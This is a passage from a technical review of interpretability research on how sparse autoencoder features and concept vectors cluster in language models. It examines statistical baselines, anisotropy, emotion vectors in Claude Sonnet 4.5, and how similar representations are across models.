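Li and colleagues then clustered the same features by decoder cosine alone and compared the two sets of groups using adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groups. They also trained a logistic regression to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder direction, and tested it on the 20 per cent of features left out of training. Both tests gave results far above chance. Pairs of features with a higher cosine also tended to have a higher phi coefficient, though this relationship was weaker at layer 0 than at layer 12.

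### What the two baselines rule out

Li and colleagues tested the agreement between clusterings by shuffling the labels of the cosine-based groups. The real agreement was 954 standard deviations above the shuffled results. They tested the logistic regression by replacing the decoder directions with random ones, and the accuracy with the real directions was 74 standard deviations higher than with the random ones.

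These figures clearly show that direction and firing are related, but they are a poor measure of how closely. With 16,000 features, the scores for shuffled labels hardly vary. If both clusterings had two groups of equal size, those scores would have a standard deviation of only about 0.00006, and 954 standard deviations would be an adjusted mutual information of about 0.06. With ten equal groups, the adjusted mutual information would be about 0.16. Either value would mean that the two clusterings overlap only slightly, so the score itself is more informative than its significance.

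The random directions come from an isotropic distribution, so they lack the unequal variance of real decoder directions. Matching that covariance would change little, because random directions would still be unrelated to when a feature fires, and a classifier could do no better than chance.

The shuffle preserves the decoder's covariance. Reassigning the cosine-based labels among features has the same effect as reassigning the decoder vectors and clustering them again. The set of vectors keeps its mean, covariance and clusters, and only the pairing between vectors and features changes. Anisotropy alone would produce the same agreement before and after the shuffle, so it cannot explain the result.

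### Whether a shared factor drives both

Anisotropy could still contribute if a third factor influences both a feature's direction and which other features it fires with. Firing frequency is one candidate. The phi coefficient is 0 on average for unrelated features, but its maximum depends on how often each feature fires. Two features that both fire in 1 per cent of blocks can have a phi coefficient of 1, but if one fires in 1 per cent and the other in 50 per cent, it can't exceed 0.10, even if the rare feature never fires without the common one. Features of similar frequency are therefore more likely to end up in the same lobe.

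A feature's frequency is also related to its direction. Li and colleagues ordered the features of a similar SAE by frequency and found that the last third pointed more towards the high-variance principal components of the activations than the rest did.

Two other results suggest that frequency is not the main explanation. First, the simple matching coefficient, which is the fraction of blocks in which two features either both fire or both don't, depends much more on frequency than phi does. It is 0.98 for two unrelated features that each fire in 1 per cent of blocks, but only 0.90 for two features that each fire in half the blocks and have a phi coefficient of 0.8. If frequency caused the match with geometry, this coefficient should have matched the geometry better than phi did, but it matched less well. Second, frequency alone doesn't explain why one lobe responds to code and another to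 dialogue.

The mean direction is a more serious candidate. Zhang and Wang (2026) found in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that activations cluster around a dominant mean direction and that the encoder vectors, which determine when each feature fires, are nearly perpendicular to it. An encoder vector within, say, 40 degrees of the mean would make its feature fire on almost every token, which the sparsity constraint prevents. The constraint does not restrict decoder directions in this way.

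The SAE's constant vector $b$ can account for only one mean, but code and prose may have different means. The features that fire on code would then have to supply the difference. Suppose the decoder directions of these features are otherwise orthogonal, but each includes the same "code" component at 0.3 times the length of its own distinctive part. The cosine between any two of them would be $0.09/1.09$, or about 0.08. Cosines between random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions have a standard deviation of about 0.02, so a clustering algorithm could easily detect this. The lobe would be real, but it would reflect one property, "this text is code", shared by thousands of features, rather than a resemblance among the concepts used in code.

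The clustering method may also be sensitive to the mean. Spectral clustering normally scales each link by the total strength of each feature's links. Li and colleagues define a link as the dot product $d_i \cdot d_j$, so the total for feature $i$ is

$$\sum_{j \neq i} d_i \cdot d_j = N\, d_i \cdot \bar{d} - 1$$

where $N$ is the number of features and $\bar{d}$ is the mean decoder direction. How far a feature points along the mean therefore affects how the algorithm weights it.

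A restricted shuffle would resolve most of this uncertainty. A researcher could group features with similar firing frequency and a similar cosine with the mean decoder direction into bins, then shuffle the cosine-based labels only within each bin. This baseline preserves the covariance and any relationship that comes from frequency or the mean. If the real agreement is still well above the baseline, those two factors do not explain it. The test would take almost no computation because the clusters stay the same.

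To test for a shared "code" component, one could also use separate texts to estimate the difference between the mean activations for code and prose, remove that direction from every decoder vector, and repeat the clustering. If the match disappeared, the code lobe would amount to a single direction.

### Analogies hidden by word length

Li and colleagues also looked for analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen". If a model represents a relation by a fixed direction, then subtracting "man" from "woman" should give roughly the same vector as subtracting "king" from "queen", and the four points should form a parallelogram. They computed the differences between all pairs of SAE decoder directions and grouped these differences with k-means, expecting one cluster per relation, but found mostly noise.

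To find out why, Li and colleagues examined layer 0 activations in Gemma-2-2b for word pairs with known relations. The direction in which the pairs' differences varied most corresponded mainly to word length. Word length matters for Austria : Vienna :: Switzerland : Bern because "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words. They call such directions distractors, though they could not always identify what a distractor represented.

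Linear discriminant analysis removed the distractors by keeping the directions where groups differ a lot compared with the spread inside each group. The groups were relations, such as country to capital. Afterwards, pairs with the same relation formed much tighter clusters, and the shapes were closer to parallelograms.

This is a plausible case of a distortion hiding structure instead of creating it, but it is weak evidence about SAE features because the improvement was in activations. The method also uses the relation labels, and in a space of 2,304 dimensions, linear discriminant analysis can form tight clusters even from randomly labelled pairs if there are few enough of them. The paper reports no results for pairs left out of the fitting. A stricter test would estimate the word-length direction from unrelated words, remove only that direction, and check whether the analogies still appear.

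### Eigenvalues and clustering entropy

The decoder directions at layer 12 are spread unevenly over the space. Li and colleagues computed the 100 largest eigenvalues of the directions' covariance matrix at each layer and found that they fall roughly as a power law, with the $i$-th eigenvalue proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.47 at layer 12, compared with 0.24 at layer 0 and 0.25 at layer 24. They suggest that the middle layers may act as a bottleneck that compresses information into fewer directions.

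The eigenvalues are mildly uneven, far less so than in the activations where one direction holds most of the variance. With an exponent of 0.47, the largest of the 100 eigenvalues is about nine times the smallest, and the 100 directions are equivalent to about 71 equally used ones. At layer 0, the ratio is about three and the equivalent number is about 93.

The bottleneck interpretation is also uncertain because this calculation weights every feature equally, however rarely it fires. If the SAE splits one broad topic into hundreds of specialised features, the variance of the decoder directions becomes more concentrated even if the activations stay the same. The result therefore neither supports nor contradicts the mid-depth peak in intrinsic dimension, which researchers measured on activations.

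The paper's last result concerns how strongly the features cluster at each layer. Li and colleagues reduced the decoder directions to 100 dimensions and estimated their entropy $H$ from nearest-neighbour distances. They then subtracted $H$ from $H_{\text{gauss}}$, the entropy of a normal distribution with the same covariance, which is the highest possible for that covariance. They call the difference, $H_{\text{gauss}} - H$, clustering entropy. More structure lowers $H$, so a *higher* clustering entropy should mean stronger clustering.

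The paper states that the features are strongly clustered, particularly in the middle layers, and also that clustering entropy is reduced there. These statements contradict each other under the paper's own definition of clustering entropy.

The formula for the normal distribution is wrong as printed. In $d$ dimensions, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the covariance matrix, the entropy should be

$$H_{\text{gauss}} = \frac{d}{2}\,(1 + \log 2\pi) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \log \lambda_i$$

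The paper omits the $\frac{1}{2}$ before the sum. Doubling the length of every vector multiplies each eigenvalue by 4 and should raise both entropies by $d \log 2$, leaving their difference unchanged. With the printed formula, $H_{\text{gauss}}$ rises by $2d \log 2$, so the vectors seem more clustered only because they are longer.

The error also affects comparisons between layers because it adds half the sum of the log eigenvalues, and Li and colleagues report that this sum varies with depth. If their code contains the same error, the curve partly measures the overall spread of the directions. If the error is only a misprint, the curve shows that clustering is weakest in the middle layers, the opposite of their conclusion. Applying the nearest-neighbour estimator to a normal sample with the same covariance and size would avoid the formula and cancel much of the estimator's bias in 100 dimensions.

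### Related features with unrelated directions

Features that jointly represent one concept can have dissimilar decoder directions. Many concepts vary continuously or in a cycle, and models often represent them along a curve or surface, which researchers call a concept manifold. Days of the week, for example, lie roughly on a circle. An SAE could represent that circle with four features pointing along the positive and negative directions of two perpendicular axes. Any two would have a cosine similarity of 0 or −1, so clustering by cosine similarity would separate all four.

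*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines SAEs trained on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and finds that they usually cover a manifold with many overlapping features, each responding to one region. For calendar years, some features fired on years with the same last digit, and others indicated the decade.

They then tested which of five similarity measures could recover the groups, using nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature. The three concepts separated clearly when similarity was measured by the probability that one feature fires given that another does, but not when it was measured by decoder cosine or by the correlation between the features' strengths.

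The other successful measure came from an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets. Let $s_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ fires on a token and −1 if it does not. The model sets the log-probability of each pattern of firing to

$$\log p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} s_i\, J_{ij}\, s_j$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ fires on its own, and $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between two features after allowing for all the others. Bhalla and colleagues introduced this step because features that fire almost everywhere dominate raw co-occurrence counts. A strongly negative $J_{ij}$ can also indicate a shared manifold, because features for different parts of the same manifold tend not to fire together. A search for groups of features with strong links of either sign found manifolds for temperature, colours and political bias, as well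 as one the researchers had not been looking for, which represents uncertainty about scientific measurements.

The test covered only nine features, which the researchers chose because they helped to reconstruct the manifolds. But the theoretical reason that cosine similarity fails applies more generally, because SAE training does not require features of one concept to point in the same direction.

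This is compatible with the lobes that Li and colleagues found. Those lobes contain thousands of features and correspond to broad types of text, whereas Bhalla and colleagues looked for small groups within a single concept. The two studies also define co-occurrence differently. "Monday" and "Tuesday" features rarely fire on the same token but often fire within the same 256 tokens, so they can look mutually exclusive in one study and closely related in the other.

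Conversely, features with similar directions can fire on different tokens. Zhang and Wang examined pairs of features with closely aligned decoder directions. In 21.5 per cent of the pairs, the two features fired on largely separate tokens. In another 15.3 per cent, one feature fired mostly on a subset of the tokens where the other fired.

Two features with similar decoder directions can affect a model's output in similar ways even if they rarely fire together. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions have a cosine of 0.74, but in a sample where they fired 316 and 57 times, they fired together only 7 times. When Zhang and Wang added each direction to the model's activations at places where neither feature fires, the two had almost the same effect on the model's output, with a cosine of 0.94 between the changes.

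Across many features, decoder cosine tracks similarity in meaning to some extent. Zhang and Wang compared it with the similarity of the features' written descriptions and found a rank correlation of 0.42.

### What can raise decoder cosines

SAE features lie much closer to their nearest neighbours than random directions do. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) measured this for several SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. Among 16,000 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, a typical nearest neighbour has a cosine similarity of about 0.08, and among 262,000 it has about 0.09. The SAEs' decoder directions had substantially higher values, though few were extreme.

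Uniformly random directions are a lenient baseline for decoder directions, which vary more along some dimensions than others. If the decoder directions were spread over only 200 effective dimensions, the typical nearest-neighbour cosine among 16,000 of them would be about 0.27 by chance alone. Comparing the measured cosines with those of random directions that have the decoder's covariance would show how much closeness remains to be explained. This closeness could come largely from anisotropy, unlike the match with firing patterns.

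Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 features with a neighbour at a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the one SAE where Michaud and colleagues investigated these neighbours, all of them were dead, meaning that they never fired in more than 250 million tokens. Many of the live features responded to single digits or letters. Researchers should remove dead features before looking for clusters, because such high similarities could otherwise be mistaken for many features crowding along one manifold.

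A shared offset can also reach the decoder directions through the token embeddings. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* reports that single-token features in layer 0 of GPT-2 are more tightly clustered than other features. Without centring, their average decoder cosine was 0.103, which is 4.7 times the 0.022 for other features. Single-token features also had an average cosine of 0.67 with the embedding of their own token, compared with 0.39 for other features.

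If each single-token feature has a cosine of about 0.67 with its token's embedding, and the remaining parts of the features are unrelated, the cosine between two such features should be about $0.67^2$ (0.45) times the cosine between their embeddings. An average of 0.103 between features then requires an average of only 0.23 between embeddings. Adler and colleagues' measurements imply an average of 0.44 at GPT-2's input for the thousand most frequent tokens, so the embeddings' offset could explain the entire figure. The same reasoning predicts 0.035 for the other features, somewhat above the measured 0.022. The single-token features may therefore cluster more tightly mainly because they follow the embeddings more closely. Centring the embeddings and removing their mean direction from the decoder vectors would test this.

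The paper also reports a lower intrinsic dimension for single-token features, 60 compared with 118. But it compares a few hundred features with more than 20,000. Smaller samples tend to give lower estimates, so a fair comparison needs samples of equal size.

### Features that respond to the length of an activation

Some features fire together because of the length of the activation rather than its direction. In an ordinary SAE, whether feature $i$ fires on activation $x$ depends on the dot product of $x$ with the encoder vector $w_i$, and this product grows with the length of $x$. A token with a long activation therefore scores high on many features, even those that fit its direction poorly. The length has little effect on the model's predictions, because most modern transformers rescale each activation before a layer processes it. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, tested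 this in Qwen3-8B by swapping either the directions or the lengths of activations between random tokens. Swapping directions changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping lengths.

They then trained SAEs in which the score depends on $\|x\|^a \cos(w_i, x)$ and $a$ is learned. Setting $a = 1$ gives the ordinary score, and $a = 0$ gives pure cosine. The learned value was about 0.26. When each feature had its own exponent, none exceeded 0.5.

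Naihin and Stambler compared an ordinary SAE with one that used a separate exponent for each feature. They matched two features if their firing patterns had a correlation of at least 0.7 and their decoder directions had a cosine above 0.7. Of the ordinary SAE's 64,450 live features, 55,789 had no match. The quarter of tokens with the longest vectors accounted for 86 per cent of these unmatched features' activations. Single features from the ordinary SAE also identified given concepts less accurately, averaging 66.7 per cent compared with 81.3 per cent for the other SAE.

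This doesn't prove that all the unmatched features are meaningless length detectors. The new SAE also had about 55,000 features without a match, so a large number of mismatches is normal. A language model asked to describe features and predict when they fire did about equally well on both SAEs. The ordinary SAE was better at detecting sentiment.

Massive activations may also account for part of the effect. Delisle and Tan found that a small share of tokens in Qwen3-8B have extremely long vectors. The SAEs in this comparison use BatchTopK, which keeps the highest scores across a whole batch of tokens, so one token with an extremely long vector could make thousands of features fire at once. Repeating the analysis without these tokens would separate their effect from that of ordinary long vectors.

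In clustering studies, features may group together by co-occurrence because they respond to the same long activation vectors. If typical lengths differ between code and prose, even lobes that match document types could partly reflect length. This risk may be smaller for the SAE that Li and colleagues used. On Gemma-2-2B, accounting for length improved concept identification by only 3.4 percentage points, and Naihin and Stambler did not test SAEs that choose active features with a threshold, as those for Gemma usually do. Adding typical activation length to the bins in the restricted shuffle would control for length directly.

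### Directions that match a concept but never respond to it

Researchers often identify an SAE feature with a concept because its decoder direction has a high cosine similarity with a known concept vector. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this method in a toy model where the true features are known. The model compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. In a good SAE, each of those 22 features had a matching decoder direction, with an absolute cosine above 0.90. But for two of them, the latent with the matching direction never fired when the feature was present, although the absolute cosines were 0.9997 and 0.9998.

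This happened because Bal ignored the sign when measuring similarity, so a cosine of −0.9997 counted as a near-perfect match. The toy model had stored some pairs of features in exactly opposite directions to save space. The SAE learned one decoder direction for each pair, and since SAE features can only have positive strengths, each fired for only one member of its pair. A signed cosine would have exposed both cases.

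Pushing the model's representation backward along one of these decoder directions still increased the missing feature about 310 times as much as it changed the others on average. A direction can therefore control a concept even though the corresponding SAE feature does not detect it.

According to the paper's abstract, up to 77 per cent of features above the 0.90 threshold were inert in a poorly trained SAE. That figure comes from the first run, in which 17 of 22 matched pairs were inert, but only one of those 17 was above the threshold. In a later, reproducible run, 18 of the 22 pairs were above the threshold, and 3 of those 18 never fired.

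Bal also applied the test to a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using concept vectors for 83 topics. Only 7 topics had a match above a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of those matches never fired. More relevant to clustering, a single decoder direction was the closest match for 8 of the 83 topics, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Three other directions were the closest matches for a total of 14 more topics.

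These directions are hubs, which a shared component can produce. If all the concept vectors contain a component that comes from how Bal wrote the prompts, the SAE feature closest to that component will match many of them. An earlier set of topics that included prompts written from a template produced more such collisions, which supports this explanation. Subtracting the average of the 83 concept vectors before matching would help test it.

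### Whether the geometry comes from the texts

Even a cluster that passes every geometric test may reflect the input texts more than the model. Activations are functions of the input, so they can retain patterns from it even if later layers don't use those patterns. For example, code and prose contain different words. If a layer only averaged the vectors of recent tokens, its activations for code and prose would form two groups. An SAE trained on those activations could learn two lobes of features even if the model did not treat programming as a distinct kind of activity.

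To get a baseline for this, a researcher could keep the architecture and the texts, replace the trained weights with random ones, train an SAE in the same way, and repeat the comparison between firing and direction. Some agreement seems likely, because even random attention mixes information from nearby tokens. Only agreement beyond that level would be evidence of something the model had learned. Li and colleagues used random directions but not a random model, so their baselines don't show whether the agreement they found exceeds that level. The weaker relationship at layer 0 doesn't show this either, because a random network would also have mixed in less context by that point.

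Comparing a trained model with a random one can show that a pattern depends on training, but not that the trained model uses the pattern. To show that, researchers have to change the activations and observe the effect. Bhalla and colleagues did this for several manifolds. When they moved activations gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the model's predictions also shifted smoothly from one day to the other. This suggests that the model uses the arrangement of the days, not just their separate directions.

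*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* tested 208 combinations of layer, model and SAE by subtracting one feature's contribution at a time. In 178 of them, removing single-token features lowered the model's score for the corresponding token significantly more than removing comparable features did. The effect on the token's rank depended on which group's SAEs the researchers used. With the LlamaScope SAEs for two Llama-based models, the token's rank at the same layer stayed within twice its original value for 96 to 98 per cent of features, which suggests that other features represented the same token. With SAEs for the two Gemma-2 models, the figure was 62 to 71 per cent.

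These experiments show that individual directions matter, but don't test whether a cluster matters as a group. To test the code lobe, one could remove the component that its decoder directions share, measure how much worse the model predicts code, and compare that with the effect of removing another direction with the same variance. If removing the shared component did no more damage, the lobe would be a real pattern in the activations that the model does not appear to rely on.

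## Clusters of concept vectors within and between models

A concept vector has a label from the start, whereas researchers have to interpret an SAE feature after training. They can therefore compare concept vectors with human judgements, with the effects of steering (adding a vector to a model's activations to change its output), and with vectors for the same concepts in other models. Clusters of concept vectors agree well with human judgements, and the cosines between the vectors partly predict the effects of steering. Agreement between models is harder to interpret because it can arise just from giving the models the same texts.

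### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. The researchers averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token onward, averaged again over each emotion's stories, and subtracted the mean across all emotions. They also ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the principal components that explained 50 per cent of the variance in those activations, and removed those components from the emotion vectors. Most of the results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

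Vectors for similar emotions, such as fear and anxiety, had high cosine similarity, while those for joy and sadness had negative cosine similarity. K-means clustering with ten clusters grouped joy with excitement and elation, sadness with grief and melancholy, and anger with hostility and frustration. The first principal component of the vectors explained 26 per cent of the variance, and the second explained 15 per cent. For the 45 emotions that also had ratings from an earlier human study, the first component correlated with valence (how pleasant an emotion is) at 0.81, and the second with arousal (how intense it is) at 0.66.

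There is no obvious reason why a rogue dimension or a shared offset would order emotions by how pleasant people find them. For 45 independent items, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.15. Many emotion words are near-synonyms, but even if they amounted to only ten independent items, the standard deviation would be 0.33 and the valence correlation would still be well above chance. The arousal correlation would then be only two standard deviations above chance. Arousal is also less cleanly separated, because at some layers it is a mixture of the second and third components.

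Sofroniew and colleagues do not find this geometry surprising. They expect a simple embedding model might show similar structure on the same stories, or even on the emotion words alone. The clusters would then show that Claude's activations preserve emotional differences between texts, as much simpler systems can.

### What the construction excludes

Subtracting the mean across emotions cancels any constant offset. It also cancels most of the effect of topic, because every emotion has stories on the same 100 topics. Starting the averages at the 50th token excludes the first token, where massive activations usually occur, but the averages would still include any massive activations from the 50th token onward.

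Removing the neutral-text components, a form of top-component removal, suppresses directions that dominate ordinary text. It can miss a direction that varies little in neutral transcripts but a lot in emotional stories, such as one that responds to exclamation marks. If the transcripts included tokens with massive activations, a single component could account for the whole 50 per cent, and the step would remove little else. The qualitative findings held without this step, so the clusters do not depend on it.

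The variance is still unequal across directions. If the 171 vectors have similar lengths, the variance shares of 26 and 15 per cent imply that they effectively use between 6 and 11 directions. The root-mean-square cosine between two emotions must then lie between about 0.29 and 0.42. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore ordinary in this set, though it would be far above chance for random directions. Much of this concentration of variance comes from valence, so correcting for it would also remove part of the finding.

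The average cosine is almost uninformative after centring. For $K$ centred vectors of equal length, it is always $-1/(K-1)$. The vectors sum to zero, so the squared length of their sum is also zero, which gives $K + \sum_{i \ne j} \cos(v_i, v_j) = 0$, where the sum runs over $K(K-1)$ ordered pairs. For 20 vectors the average is −0.053, whether all 20 are equally far apart or ten point one way and ten point the opposite way, so a low average cosine is not evidence that the concepts are well separated.

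### Whether cosine predicts the effects of steering

Steering can test whether the geometry affects the model's behavior. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude pairs of activities drawn from a set of 64, asked which it preferred, and converted the answers into Elo scores, as used in chess. An activity's score correlated with how strongly it activated the "blissful" vector (0.71) and the "hostile" vector (−0.74). Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity's description raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, while adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the correlation measured before steering predicted the size of the steering effect ($r = 0.85$).

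This shows that the vectors affect the model's choices, but it provides less evidence about the ten clusters. If only the valence component of each vector affected preferences, $r$ would still be high, because pleasant emotions would raise scores and unpleasant ones would lower them. The researchers also chose the 35 emotions to cover both strongly positive and strongly negative correlations, which tends to increase $r$. Repeating the experiment with the valence direction removed from every vector would show whether anger and fear, for example, have distinct effects.

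Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, tested cosine more directly. They used token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, from three Gemma-3 models. For each of 28 scales, such as kind–cruel, they took the differences between ten pairs of antonyms, scaled each to unit length, and averaged them. They then moved a word's embedding along one scale by 35 per cent of the embedding's length, restored the original length, and asked the model about the word on the other scales. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful", for instance, also made the model more likely to call it kind.

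These side effects grew roughly in proportion to the cosine between the two scales. In the 1-billion-parameter model, they reached about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned scales. A linear readout of the embeddings would produce this pattern. If the model computes a word's kindness as the dot product of the word's vector with a kindness direction $d_g$, then moving that vector a distance $a$ along another unit direction $d_f$ changes the result by $a\, d_f \cdot d_g$.

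Similarity in meaning could also explain it. The cosines between scales correlated at 0.76 with the correlations between the same scales in a survey of 1,750 people. A word that has become more "beautiful" may seem kinder because the model has learned that people associate beauty with kindness, whatever the angle between the two directions. One could separate these explanations by examining pairs of scales where cosine and human association disagree.

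In the same study, the positions of words along the raw directions correlated with human ratings at between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the scale, and whitening the embeddings lowered the average correlation by about 20 per cent. The non-orthogonality between scales therefore contains information about meaning, at least in token embeddings. The study plots side effects only against raw cosines, so it doesn't show whether whitened cosines would predict them better or worse.

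Zeng and colleagues tested whether cosine predicts how well vectors transfer between text and images. They divided the effect of a text vector on generated images by the effect of the corresponding image vector, and called this ratio recovery. They also computed recovery for transfer from images to text. The table shows the rank correlations of the cosine between the two vectors with recovery and with the transferred vector's own effect.

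| Model | Transfer | Correlation with recovery | Correlation with effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAR | Text to image | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| UniAR | Image to text | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Emu3.5 | Text to image | −0.27 | 0.42 |
| Emu3.5 | Image to text | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Liquid | Text to image | −0.12 | 0.32 |
| Liquid | Image to text | 0.69 | 0.35 |

With both directions averaged and all models combined, the correlation between cosine and recovery was 0.38. The negative values probably arise because recovery is a ratio. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, image vectors steered images poorly, so the denominator was small and unreliable. All six correlations with the effect itself are positive, though some are close to zero. Each correlation uses 21 points, but these are seven concepts measured at three depths, so they are weaker evidence than 21 independent points.

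Concept vectors could transfer between text and images even when their cosine was near zero. In the middle layers of Emu3.5, the text and image vectors for size had a cosine of −0.02, but the text vector steered image size 1.44 times as well as the image vector did. Noise in the vectors is unlikely to explain such low cosines. When each vector was rebuilt from two random halves of the examples, the two versions had a cosine of at least 0.91, except for the image vectors for emotion and left–right position in Emu3.5 and Liquid. Even for the vector with the lowest value, 0.45, noise should shrink its cosine with another vector by only about a fifth. Transfer may still work because later layers map different directions onto the same output.

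In UniAR and Liquid, 30 of 42 cosines exceeded the random-direction baseline by more than two standard deviations. A stricter baseline would compare one concept's text vector with other concepts' image vectors, since those pairs share the model's dominant directions and the same construction method.

### The same emotions in twelve small models

If emotion clusters reflect something general about language, different models should arrange emotions similarly. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compared 21 emotions, including "neutral", in twelve models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models came from six families, each with a base model and an instruct version further trained to follow instructions. Jeong ran the same short passages through every model, averaged the last token's activation over each emotion's passages, and subtracted the mean across emotions.

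Vectors from different models have different widths, so they can't be compared directly. Jeong used representational similarity analysis, computing a dissimilarity matrix of the 210 cosines between pairs of emotions for each model, then correlating the entries across models by rank. The correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.92 among the instruct models of five families, and were at least 0.91 between the base and instruct versions within each family.

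Shuffling the emotion labels in one matrix should give correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.07, so these results are far above chance. However, the correlations compare only the order of the cosines, not their size. In the two Llama instruct models, the 210 cosines had a standard deviation of about 0.10. If their average was near −0.05, as centring implies for vectors of equal length, a pair two standard deviations above the average had a cosine of about 0.15. The clusters were therefore loose, even though the order of the cosines was similar across models.

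The shared passages may explain much of this agreement. Jeong also compared vectors from passages a model read with vectors from text it generated. The matrices from the two methods correlated at only 0.09 in Mistral 7B and 0.36 in Llama 3.1 8B. Changing the method within one model thus altered the geometry far more than changing the model while keeping the passages. The methods also differ in other ways, such as the token position, so the difference in texts may not be the only cause. A useful baseline would be a matrix computed from word counts or simple word vectors for the same passages. If it also correlated with every model's matrix at 0.7 or more, the agreement would be weak evidence of what the models had learned.

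Jeong's method for choosing a layer has a weakness too. For each model, Jeong used the layer where the average cosine among the 21 centred vectors was lowest, reasoning that the emotions were most separate there. But if the centred vectors at every layer had equal lengths, this average would always be −0.05, the lowest possible value, so layers can differ on this criterion only because the lengths are unequal. The criterion may therefore reject a layer where one emotion, perhaps "neutral", lies far from the rest, even if the other emotions are well separated.

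### Why rescaling the matrices cannot help

The sixth family, Gemma-3 1B, was an exception. The base model's matrix correlated at only 0.17 to 0.25 with all the others, including its own instruct version's. Jeong attributes this to anisotropy, since the model's average cosine was 0.997. Jeong first tried to correct for it by subtracting a constant from each matrix and dividing by the matrix's standard deviation.

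Jeong then noticed that this cannot change the correlation. Let $x$ and $y$ be the lists of entries from two matrices, and replace them with $x' = a + bx$ and $y' = c + ey$, where $b$ and $e$ are positive. Constants do not affect covariance, so

$$r(x', y') = \frac{b\,e\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)}{b\,\sigma_x \cdot e\,\sigma_y} = r(x,y)$$

The rank correlation also stays the same, because multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant preserves the order of the entries. The effect of an offset on vectors of equal length, $\rho + (1-\rho)c$, is a rescaling of this kind, so the offset could not have lowered the correlations even if centring had not already removed it.

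A distortion has to affect some emotions more than others to change the result. Suppose one coordinate holds a share $s_i$ of the squared length of vector $i$, with the same sign in every vector, and let $c_{ij}$ be the cosine on the remaining coordinates. The full cosine is

$$\cos(v_i, v_j) = \sqrt{s_i s_j} + \sqrt{(1-s_i)(1-s_j)}\; c_{ij}$$

If vectors $A$ and $B$ each have a share of 0.5 and are otherwise orthogonal, their cosine is 0.5. If $C$ has a share of 0 and a cosine of 0.3 with $A$ on the other coordinates, the full cosine of $A$ and $C$ is 0.21. $A$ therefore appears closer to $B$ than to $C$, and rescaling the finished matrix cannot reverse this order.

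A correction therefore has to adjust the vectors before their cosines are computed, for example by standardising each coordinate or removing the top components. The variances or components should be estimated from a large sample of ordinary text, since whitening 21 vectors by their own covariance would make all the cosines equal. Jeong applied no such correction and recommends treating models with an average cosine above 0.95 as unreliable.

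### Possible causes of the Gemma result

Jeong computed the figure of 0.997 from the uncentred activations of twenty short neutral sentences, such as "Today is Tuesday," and not from the emotion vectors. Most of it presumably reflects an offset that the emotion vectors no longer contain. The offset had little apparent effect in other models. Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 had average cosines of 0.85 and 0.63, and their emotion matrices still correlated at 0.81. Gemma's instruct version had an average cosine of 0.982, and its emotion matrix correlated at 0.53 to 0.63 with those of the five main families.

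Jeong describes the base model's emotions as poorly differentiated, but the standard deviation of the cosines between its emotion vectors was 0.333, the highest of all twelve models and twice that of the instruct version. That spread, with an average cosine near −0.05, implies that the 21 vectors effectively use about 6 directions, compared with about 17 in Llama 3.2, so one or a few directions must dominate. A rogue dimension is a plausible candidate, because Nguyen and colleagues found one in Gemma-3-1B. Its share of a negation vector's squared length varied widely between languages, and such unequal shares can reorder the cosines.

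Numerical error is another possible explanation. Jeong ran the models in fp16, a 16-bit number format that cannot store values above 65,504. The base model returned invalid values from about layer 12 onward, but the analysis used layer 9. The rounding error from storing the activations is probably too small to explain the result, because an average cosine of 0.997 means that sentence vectors still differ from their mean by about 5 per cent of their length, while fp16 rounding changes each coordinate by at most 0.05 per cent. Errors that build up over several layers could be larger.

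Jeong's other experiments show that numerical precision can matter a lot. Vectors from the same model in fp16 and in an 8-bit format had a matrix correlation of only 0.22 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama 3.1. The models generated their own text in that experiment, so the difference in precision may also have changed the text.

The invalid values also weaken Jeong's claim that instruction training moved Gemma's best layer from 9 to 15, which Jeong interprets as part of a reorganisation of immature representations. The base model had no usable values at layer 15, so the search could not have selected that layer. Running the model in a numerical format with a wider range, as Jeong suggests, and then standardising the vectors would help to show whether the shift came from training or from the invalid values.

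### How width and layer search inflate similarity

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a broader claim about agreement between models. Under this hypothesis, networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. Much of the evidence consists of similarity scores that rise with model size. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that two features of larger models can raise these scores without real convergence.

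One is width. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the dot products between all pairs of items in one model with those in the other. For centred matrices $X$ and $Y$ with one row per item, the linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

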